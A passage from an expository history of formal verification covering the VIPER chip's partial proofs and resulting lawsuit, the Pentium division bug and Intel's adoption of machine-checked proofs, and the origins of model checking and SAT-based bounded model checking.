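Two of their objections don't depend on readers. First, somebody has to turn an informal wish into a formal specification, and no proof covers that step. The English chemical reactor had shown the danger, since its computer did exactly what its programmers had been told to make it do. Second, people who believe a program is correct may remove its protections. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected users to have proved that there would be none. AECL showed similar confidence in software when it left the Therac-20's protective circuits out of the Therac-25.

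The replies were heated. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, quotes one critic who did not think that "a general election" should decide whether a theorem is correct. Edsger Dijkstra called the paper "a political pamphlet from the middle ages", but he agreed that long formal proofs are unconvincing and wanted short ones that a person could understand. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport sent a *Letter to the Editor*. He later wrote that the paper made excellent observations but presented a choice between ignoring verification and believing its most naive supporters, of whom there were unfortunately quite a few.

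The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that people must read a proof before they can trust it. Computers are good at checking long, shallow arguments. People then need to read only the specification and the checking program, which they can reuse for every later proof. De Millo and his colleagues thought automatic verifiers "out of the question", partly because formal proofs can be impossibly long. They imagined a programmer who repeatedly submits a program and never receives the message "VERIFIED". But checking a proof is generally much easier than finding one, and a person can guide the search. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, who had used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem in 1976, argued that humans are more likely than machines to make mistakes in long calculations.

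The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof can establish facts about an abstract algorithm but can't guarantee what a program running on a computer will do, because that is a physical process. The proof about the mixer in the first section shows that the formula sets `run` to false when the door is open, but it can't show that the switch on the motor hasn't welded shut. Stress calculations for bridges have the same limit, and that is no reason for engineers to stop making them. Fetzer's point matters most when somebody claims to have proved the device itself correct.

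### A chip designed for proof

By the time Fetzer's paper appeared, VIPER's sellers were already making that claim. VIPER, the Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability, came from the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British defence laboratory in Malvern. John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott designed it for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power. Cullyer wrote in *Hardware integrity* that ordinary commercial chips were unsuitable because manufacturers documented their instructions imprecisely and changed popular designs while they were still on sale. VIPER had few instructions and no interrupts (signals that make a processor drop one task for another), and it stopped whenever it detected an error.

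The designers described the chip at four levels. The top level was a mathematical function from the contents of the memory and registers before an instruction to their contents after it. The second, the "major state" level, divided each instruction into phases, such as fetching it and doing the arithmetic. The third, the block model, described the main components and their connections. The fourth described the logic gates. The plan was to prove that each level correctly implemented the one above it, which would show that the gates implemented the top level.

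Cullyer proved the first link by hand in three weeks. RSRE then hired Avra Cohn of Cambridge University to redo the work with HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof while a person guides it. This took six months and more than a million inference steps, and she found that Cullyer's proof was wrong. In the major-state description, for example, the chip checked the previous instruction for legality instead of the one it had just fetched. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, take this as evidence that machines should check such proofs. The error is also evidence against De Millo and his colleagues, because the hand proof was the kind people could read.

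The corrected proof was complete but established little. Cohn explained in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that the same expression stood for the arithmetic unit at both levels, so her proof did not cover how the unit worked. The proof would have held even if the unit computed every sum incorrectly.

Arithmetic first appeared in the block model, which Cohn tried to connect directly to the top level. RSRE had supplied part of the model as diagrams, and she had to guess how some of the pieces fitted together. In her first version she swapped the names of two lines, derived plausible results, and noticed the mistake only later, by chance. She eventually worked out what each instruction did in the block model, which took several million more steps, but did not finish proving that these results matched the top level.

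Addition shows what remained to be done. Take two 32-bit words, *r* and *m*, read as ordinary binary numbers, and let *r*₃₁ and *m*₃₁ be their leading bits. The top level copied each leading bit into an extra place before adding, and the block model did not. The sums were

top level: *r* + *m* + 2³²(*r*₃₁ + *m*₃₁)

block model: *r* + *m*

Both levels then kept only the last 32 bits. The sums differ by a multiple of 2³², which can't affect those bits, so the answers agree. A mathematician would accept this as a proof that addition gives the same result at both levels. Proving it in HOL required a formal theory of bit strings, which nobody had yet written. Cohn had limited resources and thought the research value too small to justify the remaining work. She gave her derivations to RSRE's designers, who looked through them and found no obvious errors.

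Below the block model, RSRE relied on a form of simulation it called "intelligent exhaustion". If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so one test can cover both cases. Applying this throughout a circuit can, in principle, cover every possible input with far fewer tests. RSRE ran more than 6,000 test patterns and found errors that it thought ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed. But it never proved that the patterns covered every case. It also checked the arithmetic unit only in four-bit slices, and used conventional engineering arguments to show that the slices worked together.

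| Levels compared | Method | Result by 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Top level and major states | Machine-checked proof | Complete, but did not examine arithmetic |
| Top level and block model | Machine-checked derivation | Final comparison unfinished |
| Block model and gates | Simulation | No proof that the tests covered every case |

The top-level specification did not cover an operator resetting the chip or the memory failing to respond in time, so no proof against it could show that VIPER handled either event safely. According to Brock and Hunt, the formal specification also omitted negative numbers, although programmers would certainly use them.

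None of this means the chip was faulty. In August 1989 RSRE rechecked the gates of a newer version with a tool based on Randal Bryant's work on comparing logical formulas. The tool confirmed everything except some comparators that had too many inputs for it to handle. In a foreword to Brock and Hunt's report, Kershaw said he was confident in the design because of careful informal argument, simulation and tests of real chips. He accepted Fetzer's point that nobody can strictly claim to have proved a physical device. RSRE had two manufacturers make the chip by different processes, partly because no proof could rule out mistakes in production.

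### The word "verified" on the market

Cohn thought that anyone who called a system "verified" should say which levels the proof connected, what behaviour it left out and what it assumed. She wrote that people could verify only descriptions of a chip and of a designer's intention, not the chip or the intention itself. She supported the research and called her paper cautious, not pessimistic. But she guessed that proofs as abstract as hers contributed fairly little to the reliability of real systems. She did not think that a design verified only at that level yet seemed significantly safer than any other for very hazardous uses.

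VIPER's promoters left out these qualifications. A brochure from Charter Technologies, a small English company that sold VIPER software and development tools under licence, advertised "a proof that the chip conforms" to its specification. Another company's promotional article said the gate-level design had been proved, a claim Cohn thought could be called false. *New Scientist* called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip". RSRE was partly responsible, because its main account, from the end of 1986, said it had used formal methods to prove the gate-level designs correct. The same paper made clear, however, that part of the proof was unfinished.

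Charter took its licence in January 1988. Cohn's critical report went to RSRE that May, but Charter said it did not see her findings until mid-1989. These dates come from a July 1990 *Computer Weekly* article, which Windley (1990) forwarded in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. The article also reported that Teknis, an Australian company developing a railway signal and crossing system with VIPER, was threatening to sue Charter and the Ministry of Defence. Marconi, which was making prototype chips, had no commercial orders and was cutting back its commitment until the ministry answered its questions. The ministry said the dispute was about how to interpret the words used to describe VIPER's dependability.

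Charter took the ministry to the High Court in January 1991. One of its complaints was that describing the chip as proved had misrepresented it. In May the Labour MP Tam Dalyell asked the government about the affair. According to Hansard (1991), the record of Parliament, the minister answered that there was "debate among theoreticians" about whether VIPER was proved. He added that nobody had found an error in the design and that the ministry was not using VIPER in any safety-critical system under its control. Charter went into liquidation before the case could be heard, so no judge ruled on the meaning of proof. Even at trial, a judge might have avoided that question by asking what an ordinary buyer would have taken the brochure to mean.

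### Cultures of proving

Sociologist Donald MacKenzie and two colleagues, Eloína Peláez and James Fleck, had predicted such a lawsuit in 1987. Mathematicians' views of what counts as a proof had changed over the centuries, and the three expected similar disagreements once money and safety depended on the answer. In a later talk, *Computers and the Sociology of Mathematical Proof* (abstract from Princeton University), MacKenzie called groups with different standards of proof "cultures of proving". His account of VIPER suggests a division between logicians, engineers and customers, although he doesn't describe it that way.

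The logicians included Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built a well-known theorem prover and defined a proof as a finite sequence of formulas, each an axiom or the result of applying a fixed mechanical rule to earlier formulas. Their colleagues Brock and Hunt judged VIPER by that standard and accepted only Cohn's first proof. Martyn Thomas, the head of a software company, expressed the engineers' standard when he argued that most of mathematics would fail the logicians' test, and that the social processes of proof were "good enough for mathematicians, and good enough for me". The customers wanted assurance that the product would work. Marconi wanted to discuss what the ministry could guarantee, and a manager at Teknis said that his company was looking for "every comfort we can get".

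The division doesn't explain the dispute very well, though, because the designers and their critics largely agreed about what the designers had proved. The trouble came from advertising that claimed more. Cohn wrote that RSRE's designers meant the same thing by "verification" as she did, a complete formal proof in an explicit logic. When Cullyer read a draft of Brock and Hunt's criticisms, he repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margin. Thomas made his argument only after the lawsuit had stopped, and it would not have justified the claim. An informal proof can skip steps that any competent reader could fill in, as in the addition example, but RSRE could not show that its 6,000 patterns covered every case, which is a gap even in an informal proof.

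Thomas's appeal to social processes also reversed the 1979 argument of De Millo and his colleagues, who had said that verifications could not earn trust because no community would read them. Cohn, and then Brock and Hunt, did read VIPER's verification, going through it link by link and publishing what was missing. They read it because RSRE and NASA paid them to, unlike mathematicians who share proofs informally with colleagues, but they found the errors.

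### Dispute or cost

The dispute hurt VIPER's sellers, but evidence that it slowed the use of proof elsewhere is much harder to find. In April 1991, during the lawsuit, the Ministry of Defence issued an interim standard, Def Stan 00-55, that called for formal proof of the programs most critical to safety. The standard settled what counted as proof for its own purposes by defining "Formal Proof" much as Boyer and Moore had, and by ranking it above "Rigorous Argument", the kind found in scientific papers. It still allowed rigorous argument as a lower level of assurance, because formal proofs would take so much of skilled people's time.

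Practical constraints mattered at almost every other point as well. The machine-checked version of Cullyer's three-week proof took six months, and Cohn's second proof stopped when the remaining work no longer seemed worth the effort. At a NASA workshop, Kershaw (1990), in *VIPER project*, said the most obvious lesson was how much time and effort formal methods needed. He traced most of the problems to the interfaces between different languages, such as those used for proofs and simulation. MacKenzie reports that buyers did not want to give up familiar processors, known bugs included, for a new chip with new software, and that VIPER was too simple and slow for many of them. Government policy also prevented the ministry from requiring its contractors to use it.

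So cost was probably the main obstacle, though one chip is too little evidence to be sure, and a customer who had read about the lawsuit might have used cost as a polite excuse. Formal proofs of real programs and chips were still fairly rare in the mid-1990s. Charter had hoped to sell proof to customers who could manage without it. Intel would soon have reason to pay for proofs of its own chips.

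## The Pentium division bug and formal verification at Intel

In October 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found a division error in Intel's new Pentium processor while adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. Three computers with the processor got 1/824,633,702,441 wrong, while his older machines got it right. Intel's technical support dismissed his report, so he emailed a dozen magazines and individuals. By Christmas Intel had promised to replace every faulty Pentium.

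Intel had been funding research on proof since 1990, before the bug that engineers often cite as the reason chip makers began to prove their designs correct. The bug changed what Intel was willing to pay for, but the company then took well over ten years to trust proofs enough to let them replace most of the testing of even one part of a processor.

### A table with missing entries

The Pentium divided numbers much as people do on paper, one digit at a time, except that it worked in base 4. If *p* is the current remainder and *d* is the divisor, the chip picks a digit *q* and computes the next remainder:

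*p* := 4(*p* − *qd*)

In long division on paper, each digit has to be exactly right. The Pentium allowed −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 as digits, so if one digit was slightly too big, the next could be negative to correct it. The chip could therefore choose each digit by looking up just the leading bits of *p* and *d* in a table of 2,048 entries (Shirriff, 2024, *Intel's $475 million error*).

The method works only if the remainder *p* stays between −8*d*/3 and 8*d*/3. A suitable digit *q* brings *p* − *qd* between −2*d*/3 and 2*d*/3, and multiplying that by 4 gives a new remainder within the original limits. The chip never uses the table entries outside these limits, and Intel filled them with 0. But Intel also left 0 in five entries along the upper limit that should have held 2.

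Tim Coe, who designed floating-point hardware at another company, worked out the Pentium's division method from its wrong answers. His most famous example is 4,195,835 / 3,145,727. According to the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, the correct quotient is 1.33382045, but the Pentium returned 1.333739.

The chip scales both numbers to lie between 1 and 2, which gives *p* = 1.000365 and *d* = 1.4999995, and it doubles the quotient at the end to compensate. The first eight steps are correct and leave a remainder of 3.9427. This is about 2.63 times the divisor, so the next digit has to be 2. But the table entry for remainders from 3.875 to 4 and divisors from 1.4375 to 1.5 is one of the five that wrongly hold 0.

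| Ninth step | Correct table | Pentium's table |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | 2 | 0 |
| Next remainder | 4 × (3.9427 − 2.9999990) = 3.7709 | 4 × 3.9427 = 15.7709, stored as −0.2291 |
| Final quotient | 1.33382045 | 1.33373907 |

The chip can only store remainders from −8 to 8, so 15.7709 wraps round to −0.2291, much as the Therac-25's counter rolled over to zero. The chip then continues normally from a remainder that is 16 too low. Since it divided the dividend by 2²² at the start and has multiplied by 4 nine times, the loss in the original dividend is 16 × 2²² / 4⁹ = 256. In effect, the Pentium gave the right answer to 4,195,579 / 3,145,727. Lecture notes from the University of Washington (2005) show the error by calculating *x* − (*x*/*y*) × *y*, which should be zero but came to 256 on the Pentium for the original dividend and divisor.

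Intel said that a script had failed to copy five entries into the table. Shirriff photographed the circuit through a microscope, reconstructed the table from its transistors and found 16 missing entries. No division reaches 11 of them, which leaves five that matter, the same number Intel gave. He disagrees with Intel about the cause. To save time, the chip stores the remainder as two numbers without adding them, and it truncates both before the lookup. The lookup can therefore land one row too low, a difference of 1/8. Designers have to allow for this by lowering some of the table's boundaries by 1/8, but not the top one. Intel had lowered the top one too, and the 16 missing entries are consistent with that mistake. Shirriff suspects that Intel's "script" was a program that calculated the table from the wrong boundary.

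The two explanations require different checks. Comparing the chip with the designers' own calculation would have exposed the error if a script had miscopied the table. But if the calculation itself was wrong, the chip would have matched it, and only a comparison with the definition of division would have exposed the error.

Intel fixed the bug by putting 2 in all the unused entries. This simplified the table's pattern enough that the circuit needed about a third fewer terms.

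### Twenty-seven thousand years or 24 days

Intel's own testers had found the bug some months before Nicely did. The company estimated that one random division in nine billion went wrong, and thought the fault "doesn't even qualify as an errata". It quietly corrected the design for later chips. After Nicely's discovery became news, Intel estimated that a typical user would meet an error once in 27,000 years. Together, these figures imply that a typical user performs about 900 divisions a day.

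IBM, which sold Pentium computers but also had a competing processor, estimated that the bug would cause one error every 24 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *30-year-old Pentium FDIV bug tracked down in the silicon*. IBM stopped shipping the computers on 12 December.

Each company had an interest in its own estimate, but the estimates also differed because the error rate depends on which numbers people divide. *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt 2005), apparently written in about 1995, describes the problem. A Pentium that did nothing except divide random numbers would make an error about every 75 minutes, but the numbers people divide aren't random. The risky divisors lie just below 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27, or just below one of those multiplied by a power of two. (Coe's 3,145,727 is 3 × 2²⁰ − 1.) Rounding errors can easily produce such a divisor, for example 2.999999 instead of 3. When Pratt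 subtracted a millionth from whole numbers under 100 and divided the results by one another, one division in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million.

Shirriff mostly sides with Intel, because Nicely appears to be the only person who noticed the bug in real work. That is decent evidence that serious errors were rare, but weaker evidence that small ones were, since someone whose spreadsheet was wrong in the ninth digit was unlikely to suspect the processor.

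In January 1995 Intel announced a charge of $475 million for the flawed Pentium. Rob Gerth, an Intel researcher, attributed it partly to "lousy crisis management" in *Verification as if your life depends on it* (2001). Intel had at first replaced chips only for customers who could convince it that they needed the accuracy, which infuriated the rest. When some of its earlier 386 processors multiplied wrongly under certain conditions, Intel had sold them with a label restricting them to simpler software, and people soon forgot about the problem. The Pentium's fault was also unusually easy to demonstrate. Dividing the same two numbers gave the same wrong answer every time, so customers could reproduce it at home. With the Therac-25, AECL had been able to tell hospitals for months that it could not reproduce the malfunctions.

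### Why testing missed it

Pratt points out that tests meant to exercise every part of a design can't cover a part that the engineers believe is unreachable, because they see no reason to test it. The tests of the mixer program failed to reveal its missing rule in much the same way.

Pratt thought random tests would have had a better chance of finding the bug, since they don't depend on what the designers believe. But simulating a chip is millions of times slower than running one. Even for the later Pentium 4, Intel simulated a total of 238 billion clock cycles before manufacture, according to *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor* (Bentley, 2001). A Pentium division took at least 34 cycles, so that many cycles would have allowed about seven billion random divisions, and Intel would have needed nine billion to expect a single error. A finished chip could do the same divisions in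 about an hour, but this testing can't happen until the chip has been manufactured.

Pratt's other lesson was that proofs checked by hand have "negative value", because they make a machine-checked proof seem unnecessary. It is unclear whether this happened at Intel. Robert Colwell, the architect of the next processor, the Pentium Pro, wrote that engineers had shrunk the table late in the project, relying on a faulty proof, and that the testers had trusted them. Shirriff doubts this account, which says the table came from the older 486 processor. The 486 had no such table, and Colwell worked in Oregon while the Pentium team was in California. Cullyer's hand proof for VIPER is a better documented example of the danger.

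### What existed before the bug

The tools that Intel turned to after 1994 already existed. John O'Leary, who joined the company to work on them, gives a timeline in *Chips with Confidence* (2016). From 1990 to 1994, Intel and an industry research consortium paid for academic work by Edmund Clarke, Randal Bryant and Carl-Johan Seger. One result was symbolic trajectory evaluation, which simulates a circuit with variables in place of zeros and ones, so that a single run covers many inputs. Intel had also been building its own verification systems since 1990.

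A new formal verification research group started work in Intel's Strategic CAD Labs in early 1995, within months of the recall. It demonstrated a method for checking arithmetic circuits by the middle of that year, and Seger joined soon afterwards. The group very likely built on earlier work, given how fast it moved.

Several people at Intel have said that the bug was the cause. Gerth wrote that the company founded the labs as a result of it. In *Formal verification of floating-point algorithms*, Harrison (2001) mentioned the bug and added that Intel "therefore" used formal verification. In *JasperGold*, McLellan (2019) quotes Bentley's recollection that management said, "Don't ever let this happen again". These people all worked on checking Intel's designs, and a famous disaster was a good argument for funding their work, so their accounts alone would not prove that the bug was the cause.

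Intel's judgments of rare errors before and after the recall provide better evidence. In 1994 it regarded a fault in one division out of nine billion as trivial. Bentley's 2001 paper describes a multiplication fault that the Pentium 4 team found by formal verification before manufacture. It would have affected about one random multiplication in 5 × 10²⁰, more than 50 billion times rarer than the division fault. At a billion multiplications a second, that is one error in about 16,000 years. Yet Bentley wrote that if the fault had gone undetected, Intel would have faced the prospect of another recall.

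AMD, Intel's main competitor, adopted proof without having paid for a recall. Its advertisements promised customers that they would not have to double-check their math. *AMD5k86 Floating-Point Division* describes how the designer of the division algorithm for the K5, AMD's first processor in the Pentium's class, worked with outside specialists to prove the algorithm correct. They used ACL2, a descendant of the theorem prover that Boyer and Moore had built. Russinoff did the same for square roots in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance*, and AMD changed the chip's microcode, the low-level program that carries out its more complicated instructions, as a result. *Formal Verification of Floating-Point RTL at AMD Using the ACL2 Theorem Prover* reports that AMD later extended the work to the floating-point units of a series of processors.

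AMD's engineers had read about the Pentium bug, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without it. It does show that universities had methods ready for a company that wanted them. These dates don't establish the causes, but they are consistent with the research making proof possible and the bug persuading Intel to hire people to do it, starting with floating-point arithmetic. Intel would probably have adopted formal verification anyway, some years later.

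### From a research project to a replacement for tests

The recall can't explain everything that followed, because most of the change came long after it. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) traces the work through four processors. In the table below, a datapath is the circuitry that carries and transforms data, and the execution cluster is the part of a processor that does the computing.

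| Processor | Who did the proofs | Main coverage | Effect on testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium Pro | Researchers, as a one-off project | Floating-point datapaths | None |
| Pentium 4 | A group inside product development | Floating point and other high-risk logic | None; testing ran separately |
| Core 2 | One team with the testers | Almost all datapaths in the execution cluster | Less testing where proofs existed |
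| Core i7 | Formal verification team, as testing wound down | The whole execution cluster | No coverage-driven testing |

On the Pentium Pro, the researchers first proved properties of selected blocks. In 1997, another bug turned up in a finished product, this time in an instruction that stores a floating-point number as an integer. By the end of 1998, they had verified the complete floating-point unit. O'Leary's timeline doesn't link these events, but a second bug in the same kind of circuit must have made partial proofs look inadequate.

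Arithmetic suited proof because engineers could say exactly what it should do. IEEE had published a standard for floating-point arithmetic in 1985. Suppose that a processor adds *a* and *b* and rounds down. Gerth gives the central requirement for the result *r* as

*r* ≤ *a* + *b* < *r* + *ulp*

where *ulp* is the gap between *r* and the next number that the format can represent. One line covers every pair of ordinary numbers, and a person can read it.

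Proving that a circuit meets such a requirement takes more work. A multiplier, for example, breaks one number into digits, multiplies the other number by each digit, and adds up the shifted results. If *B* = Σ *B*ₙ2ᵏⁿ, the circuit should compute each partial product *P*ₙ = *A* × *B*ₙ and then the sum

Σ *P*ₙ2ᵏⁿ = Σ (*A* × *B*ₙ)2ᵏⁿ = *A* × Σ *B*ₙ2ᵏⁿ = *A* × *B*

Symbolic simulation checks each stage of the circuit for all bit patterns, and a theorem prover checks the algebra that joins the stages. Intel's later theorem prover, modelled on HOL, included the formal theory of bit strings that Cohn had lacked when verifying VIPER.

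The Pentium 4 was the first Intel processor on which engineers used proof on a large scale during development. Before manufacture, Intel logged 7,855 bugs in the design. Testing by simulation found 5,809, and people reading the code found 1,554. Formal verification found just over 100, but Bentley thought that about 20 of these would have escaped every other check before manufacture. Schubert, in *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors* (2003), counts 18 such bugs and adds that nobody had since found a design error in the formally verified parts.

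Formal verification found a little over 1% of the bugs. The case for it rests on the 20 or so that, by the project's own judgement, other methods would have missed. That judgement is plausible for the multiplication fault, which random tests had practically no chance of hitting, but some of the others might have been found once Intel had real chips to test.

Kaivola and colleagues explain why a method with these results can remain marginal. If testers go first, they find most of the bugs and get most of the credit. The remaining bugs appear only in obscure situations, so formal verification finds a few of them only after a large amount of work. Mixing the two methods saves less than one might expect. Testers list all the interesting situations they can think of and try to reach them with random inputs, hoping to reach others along the way. Even if a proof shows that the chip handles half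 the list correctly, the testers still have to cover that half, or they lose the unlisted situations they would have reached while doing so. Proof therefore saves money only when it replaces the testing of an entire component.

Intel replaced coverage-driven testing, normally the main part of checking a design, with formal proof for the execution cluster of the Core i7. The cluster carries out more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small steps into which a processor breaks a program's instructions. The project began with separate teams for proof and testing, but partway through, Intel decided to wind the testing down. Engineers still used simulation to get the early design working and to check parts of it whose proofs were late.

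The proofs took about twenty person-years, with five to eight people working at a time, about as many as on an ordinary testing team or slightly more. Much of the saving in effort came from earlier projects. In Schubert's example, one proof for the Pentium 4's memory unit originally took 12 person-quarters. With better tools, adapting it to a revised chip took five, and adapting it to the next took one and a half.

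Three bugs escaped into the first Core i7 chips, and Intel corrected them before the design was ready for production:

- The specification for one store instruction was incomplete, so the proof allowed a wrong signal when the data was negative infinity.
- When two threads broadcast a setting at the same moment, the chip lost one of the values. The team had not finished verifying that circuit before manufacture.
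- For some memory operations, the cluster reported the wrong kind of fault. It correctly followed its agreed protocol with the memory cluster, but the protocol was wrong.

Simulation of the full chip had caught two other bugs that the formal work missed. Kaivola and colleagues blame three of the five misses on wrong specifications, two on late work, and none on the method. That is a fair account of the tools, but De Millo and his colleagues had warned in 1979 that no proof covers the step from what people want to a formal specification, and three of the five misses happened at that step.

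The execution cluster had fewer escaped bugs than any other cluster in the Core i7. This is encouraging, but the comparison makes formal verification look somewhat more effective than it is, because the execution cluster also had the clearest specifications and the most earlier proofs to build on.

### Testing what the proofs assumed

A proof about one part of a chip has to assume something about the rest. In *Practical Formal Verification in Microprocessor Design* (2001), Jones, O'Leary and colleagues describe the assumptions for a floating-point adder. The clocks run correctly, nobody resets the chip during an addition, and each input is either zero or an ordinary number. The Core i7 proofs all had the same general form:

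assumptions ⇒ result = specification(inputs)

A statement that a circuit's result is correct if certain assumptions hold is true whenever those assumptions are false. If a neighbouring circuit breaks an assumption, the proof is still valid but no longer guarantees anything about the result.

Intel's engineers turned the assumptions behind their proofs into checks that ran during ordinary simulation. They began on the Pentium 4, translating the assumptions by hand, and later automated the translation. By the time of the Core i7, every assumption a proof made about neighbouring circuits became a small monitor attached to simulations of the full chip. Testers ran the tests they had already planned, and the monitor reported any state that contradicted its assumption. Either the neighbouring circuit was then wrong or the assumption was too strong, and someone had to correct whichever was at fault.

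The mixer's controller can show how this works. The proof in the first section assumes that `closed` is false whenever the door is open. In a simulation of the whole machine, with a separate signal for the real position of the door, the monitor would be

`always (door_open -> !closed)`

If a tester simulated a stuck sensor to study the warning light, the monitor would report that the proof's assumption had failed, even if the tester had never heard of the proof.

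Kaivola and colleagues call the technique "extremely useful" and say it led them to refine many assumptions. They could also prove some assumptions about the cluster's own internal state, by showing that about 800 conditions all hold when the chip starts and that each step of its operation preserves them. They checked the assumptions about other clusters only with the monitors. A simulation of the full Core i7 ran at two or three clock cycles a second, and all the simulation before manufacture covered only a few minutes of a real chip's running time. A proof that covered every input could therefore depend on an assumption that Intel had checked only on a small sample of the chip's behaviour.

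### Beyond arithmetic

Intel did not prove the rest of the Core i7 correct in the same way. The parts that fetch instructions, schedule them and manage memory contain a great deal of control logic, whose behavior depends on a long history of earlier events. In 2001 Gerth estimated that one standard technique could handle about 400 state variables in circuits with complicated control. A Pentium 4 at the time had 42 million transistors. Symbolic trajectory evaluation could handle about 8,000 state variables if the control was simple. Exhaustive proof was infeasible for some modules of Intel processors. *An Experience of Complex Design Validation* reports that engineers found important bugs in those modules using semiformal verification, which searches more systematically than simulation but doesn't cover every case.

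By 2009 an Intel processor had several cores and a large amount of firmware, the built-in software that runs parts of the hardware. In *Theorem Proving in Intel Hardware Design*, O'Leary (2009) thought that both had made verification much harder than ten years earlier. Another obstacle, he wrote in 2016, was that designers outside arithmetic mostly recorded their intentions in English text, tables and diagrams, which a proof tool can't use. Formally verifying firmware also requires modelling the hardware and software around it, and he said this effort limited the use of formal methods. For firmware, Intel relied mainly on tools that scan the code for common mistakes, with only some use of proof.

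For arithmetic, though, proof had become routine. O'Leary reported that Intel applied it to virtually all the datapaths in its processors and graphics chips, with tens of designs in progress at once, and that AMD, IBM and Centaur used similar approaches. *Efficient and Exhaustive Floating Point Verification Using Sequential Equivalence Checking* opens with the $475 million cost of the Pentium bug and describes how ARM worked with the toolmaker Mentor to verify multiplication, division and square roots. The two companies also tried the method on a circuit outside the floating-point unit.

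Even within Intel, one group's success with formal verification did not lead other groups to adopt it. *Making Formal Property Verification Mainstream* (KiranKumar, Seligman and colleagues, 2017) describes a campaign to get designers in the graphics division to use the method. Specialists had been applying it to small, selected areas. The other designers knew about it, and the tools had become much easier to use, but many still considered it a job for experts. Managers were used to weekly charts of how many tests had passed. A proof was either finished or not, so they could not tell whether the work was on schedule or worth its cost.

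The campaign's organisers spent much of their effort on these problems. They built a graphical interface that set up the tools and supplied ready-made properties for common circuits. They trained 85 engineers in two weeks and appointed a local expert in each part of the division. They also split each proof into stages so that managers could follow progress, and made project deadlines depend on completing the formal work. In 12 weeks the engineers found 82 bugs (the paper also gives a figure of 84 in eight weeks). KiranKumar and colleagues calculate a return 220 times that of simulation, using their own formula. The bug count is more persuasive, because the designs had already passed a major testing milestone.

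Intel also found a cheaper way to deal with some of the bugs that reach customers. It could not repair the Pentium's division after sale because the chip's microcode was permanent. The Pentium Pro had a small memory that could load up to 60 replacement microinstructions each time the computer started. Intel had added this memory for debugging, and after the division bug it realized it could also use it to deliver repairs to customers. Shirriff writes that by 2024 Intel had used such updates for problems ranging from incorrect voltages to Spectre, a security flaw that lets an attacker extract secrets even from a processor whose arithmetic is correct.

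## Model checkers and solvers that served both chips and programs

Intel's arithmetic proofs needed specialists to guide them. Model checking needs much less guidance. An engineer supplies a design and a property, and a program searches the design's possible states for a violation. Researchers first proposed model checking for concurrent programs. Chip makers adopted it in the 1990s, and a few years later it returned to software in a different form. We can name the people who brought the method from one field to the other in most of these cases.

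### Two traffic lights

Suppose a controller runs the lights where roads A and B cross. Each light is red or green, and each road has a sensor that detects waiting cars. At each clock tick, the controller makes a light green if a car is waiting on its road and the other light is currently red. Otherwise it makes the light red.

A state is everything the controller stores, which here means the colours of the two lights. A transition is a step from one state to the next.

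| Lights now (A, B) | Possible lights at the next tick |
|---|---|
| green, red | green, red if a car is waiting on A; otherwise red, red |
| red, green | red, green if a car is waiting on B; otherwise red, red |
| red, red | any of the four combinations, depending on the cars |
| green, green | red, red |

The property to check is that the lights are never both green. The controller starts with A green and B red. A model checker lists the states the controller can reach in one step, then in two, and so on, until it finds a violation or runs out of new states. Here it finds a violation after two steps. At the first tick, no car is waiting on A, so both lights are red. At the second, a car is waiting on each road, and both lights turn green. This sequence is a counterexample that a tester who sent one car at a time would never see.

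One repair is to let B turn green only when no car is waiting on A. The two lights then can't turn green together, because A turns green only when a car is waiting there. But if cars keep arriving on A, the drivers on B wait forever. The model checker will report this only if somebody thinks to add a second property, that a waiting car eventually gets a green light. The counterexample is then a loop of states that can repeat forever.

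### From a million states to 10²⁰

Amir Pnueli had suggested stating such properties in temporal logic, which adds operators like "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. In the early 1980s, Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, independently worked out how to check them automatically. In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking* (2009), Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis recall that the early reaction was mostly "confusion and disinterest". Logicians were used to asking whether a formula could be true of anything at all, and it did not seem interesting to ask whether it was true of one particular machine.

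The practical obstacle was the number of states, which doubles with every added yes-or-no quantity. A model checker that lists states one by one can handle about a million, and a junction with twenty lights would have more. Symbolic model checking avoids the list by describing whole sets of states with formulas. The formula "light B is red" describes half of all states, however many other lights there are. Kenneth McMillan developed the idea as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, where Clarke and Randal Bryant taught. Bryant's compact way of storing formulas, the binary decision diagram (BDD), made it work. Model checkers could then handle some designs with more than 10²⁰ states.

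Several major hardware companies made symbolic model checking part of their quality assurance, according to Biere (2003). It suited circuits because a circuit has a fixed number of memory bits, while a program may keep allocating more memory as it runs. Emerson gives other reasons that apply to both circuits and programs. The method was automatic and it found bugs, which matters because most designs have some. The people checking a design could also work separately from the people producing it, an arrangement chip companies already had.

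BDDs usually worked for designs with a few hundred state variables, but on larger designs they often outgrew the computer's memory. Their size also depended on the order of the variables, which engineers sometimes had to choose by hand.

### A question for a solver

In 1999 Biere, Cimatti, Clarke and a fourth colleague proposed, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, checking only whether anything could go wrong within *k* steps, instead of working out every reachable state. They wrote the question as one formula, with a fresh copy of each variable for every step, and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. Other researchers had already used such solvers on railway control systems and on planning problems in AI. The Semiconductor Research Corporation, a consortium of chip makers, paid for part of the 1999 work.

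For the original traffic controller, let *a* and *b* mean that lights A and B are green, and let *c* and *d* mean that cars are waiting on roads A and B. The subscripts count ticks. For *k* = 2 the formula joins these four lines with "and":

start: *a*₀ ∧ ¬*b*₀

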